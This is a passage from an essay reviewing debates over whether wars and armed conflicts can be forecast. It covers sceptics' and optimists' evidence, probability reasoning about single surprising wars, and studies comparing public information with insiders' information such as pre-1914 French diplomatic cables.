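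The causes of war can also change after a forecast. Gleditsch discusses Samuel Huntington's 1993 prediction that conflicts after the Cold War would mostly be between civilisations. Huntington inferred that violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely, because both peoples are Slavic and mainly Orthodox. It is a weak defence to say that he was right at the time and could not have foreseen later pressures such as Ukraine's proposed membership of NATO. Almost any failed forecast could be excused that way, and Huntington had presented civilisations as a lasting cause of conflict. Gleditsch thinks the prediction was wrong but credits Huntington with making it explicitly and in advance.

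Statistical models have the same weakness. Gleditsch cites a study by Drew Bowlsby and colleagues that found many models with a good record have done less well recently.

### Sceptics and optimists

The academic sceptics are fairly moderate. In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) compare political violence with other things people try to predict, such as earthquakes, and ask which goals are realistic. They want to debunk myths about prediction, but they credit the field with substantial progress. In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) also reports that forecasts have become more accurate, but says little is known about how much more accurate they can become. If the remaining errors come from models, data or assumptions, accuracy should keep improving in small steps. Otherwise, some aspects of conflict may always be unpredictable.

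ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025) is much harsher and calls on the field to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". It accepts short-term warnings based on evidence but objects to forecasts made one to thirty years ahead, which often concern new wars. It claims that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about conflict zones or rates.

The claim that some wars cannot be forecast at all is hard to test. A surprising war is one that most people thought unlikely, and good forecasters will usually have thought it unlikely too. They might have said 15 per cent when others said 2 per cent. That difference is valuable over many cases, but in any single case the 15 per cent forecast looks like another failure to predict the war.

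The optimists point to forecasts that they published and later checked. Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, made monthly forecasts up to six months ahead and found them about as accurate as their model's fit to the previous ten years. Hegre and colleagues (2020) checked the published VIEWS forecasts and found them about as accurate as expected. PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* describes a comparison of forecasts made in 2011 with nine years of events. Those forecasts were reasonably accurate, more so for major conflicts than for minor ones, but missed some important regional shifts.

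These tests are mainly or entirely about violence within countries. They show that the optimists can forecast how violent a country is likely to be, but they do not answer the sceptics' doubts about new wars. Neither side offers much direct evidence on new wars between states.

Gleditsch gave his paper as a lecture five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. He accepts that there may be theoretical reasons why nobody can predict which crises become wars, and cites Gartzke's argument as one. But he rejects the view that social scientists should therefore explain events and not try to predict them. He asks why anyone should be confident that a theory is correct if it cannot help to predict new events. He also warns against "post-dictions", such as the many claims, made only after the Afghan government fell in 2021, that its fall was predictable. Forecasters should be equally wary of claims that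 a war was unforecastable, since people make those afterwards too.

### What one war can show

Suppose a forecaster gave a war a 10 per cent chance and it broke out. Critics say the right figure was 20 per cent. Their figure made the war twice as likely, so its outbreak doubles the odds that they are right rather than the forecaster. But each similar forecast that ends in peace divides those odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, so about six peaceful outcomes cancel out one war. If 10 per cent is correct, there will be nine peaceful outcomes for every war on average, which is more than enough to cancel it out.

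If a forecaster gives each of twenty independent possible wars a 10 per cent chance, and those forecasts are calibrated, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the wars will happen. People will remember the forecast for that war and forget the others. Five or more wars would be real evidence that the forecasts were too low, because calibrated forecasts would produce that many only 4 per cent of the time. A critic would need about 70 forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the true rate was 20 per cent rather than 10.

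But a single event can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. According to Gleditsch, one forecast before the 2016 American presidential election gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance of winning, and another gave Donald Trump about a one in three chance. Trump's victory was about 33 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first.

A forecaster who gave a war a 10 per cent chance may have known a good deal, because that is about twenty times the yearly risk for two neighbours with several past disputes. Such a forecast therefore does not show that the war was unforecastable.

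### Separating poor forecasts from irreducible uncertainty

If very different methods all reach about the same accuracy and then stop improving, the nature of conflict itself may limit how accurate forecasts can be. Chadefaux and Schincariol interpret their results this way because forecasts based only on recent violence match or beat those from much more complex models. Vesco and colleagues also expect accuracy to be limited because conflicts are "inherently uncertain".

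But methods that use the same data will miss the same things, and they may all be trained to predict the wrong quantity. *From Newswire to Nexus* argues that models trained to predict the level of violence can hardly learn to recognise change, because they score so well by forecasting no change. If so, all the models would stop improving at about the same accuracy, and training them directly on escalation might improve them.

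Research on civil wars shows that models using different information can forecast some wars that earlier models missed, so not all of those misses were due to irreducible uncertainty. Gleditsch and two colleagues tested models on 2000 to 2009, when 26 civil wars began. A model based on characteristics of the state, including inequality between individuals, identified four of them, while one that measured inequality between ethnic groups identified eight. Mueller and Rauh used 3.8 million newspaper articles to forecast some civil wars in countries without recent conflict, where onsets are hardest to predict.

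More data do not always help. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* reports a test using two decades of detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia, including hundreds of risk factors. The models reliably identified places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks a year ahead. This is better evidence of a limit than another finding that models with few predictors perform equally well. But the data may have lacked decisive information that existed at the time, such as the plans of armed groups.

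If forecasts are poor a year before a war and good a week before, the decisive information became available in between. It may have been secret until then, or it may not have existed because the leaders had not decided. Forecast accuracy alone cannot show which, but archives sometimes can. Better intelligence could have produced a better forecast if the government had already settled on war a year earlier. If ministers were still divided in the last week, even complete knowledge of their views would have supported only a probability.

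The most direct test is to compare forecasts that use insiders' information with forecasts that use only public information. Boussalis, Chadefaux and colleagues (2022), in *Public and Private Information in International Crises*, used declassified French diplomatic cables from 1871 to 1914 to forecast when France would enter militarized disputes. They used a topic model to measure what diplomats were writing about. Models that included these measures estimated the timing much better than models that used only public information, including the press and financial markets. Chadefaux lists a 2023 correction to the paper.

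Access to secret information could therefore have reduced some of the uncertainty that outsiders faced before 1914. The finding also supports Gartzke's premise that private information matters. But most of these disputes probably stopped short of war, and the cables came from a government that was a party to them. The cables do not show whether France's diplomats could tell which disputes would become wars.

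Insiders may also have less of an advantage in some crises. Katagiri and Min found that material actions influenced policymakers' perceptions of the other side more than public or private messages did. Outsiders can see many such actions, especially now that companies sell satellite images. Intelligence agencies could measure the insiders' advantage by asking analysts with and without access to secret reports to record probabilities for the same questions on the same dates. Secrecy would be a poor explanation for failed forecasts if the analysts with access scored no better over many crises. If they scored much better, someone could have forecast many of the wars that surprised the public.
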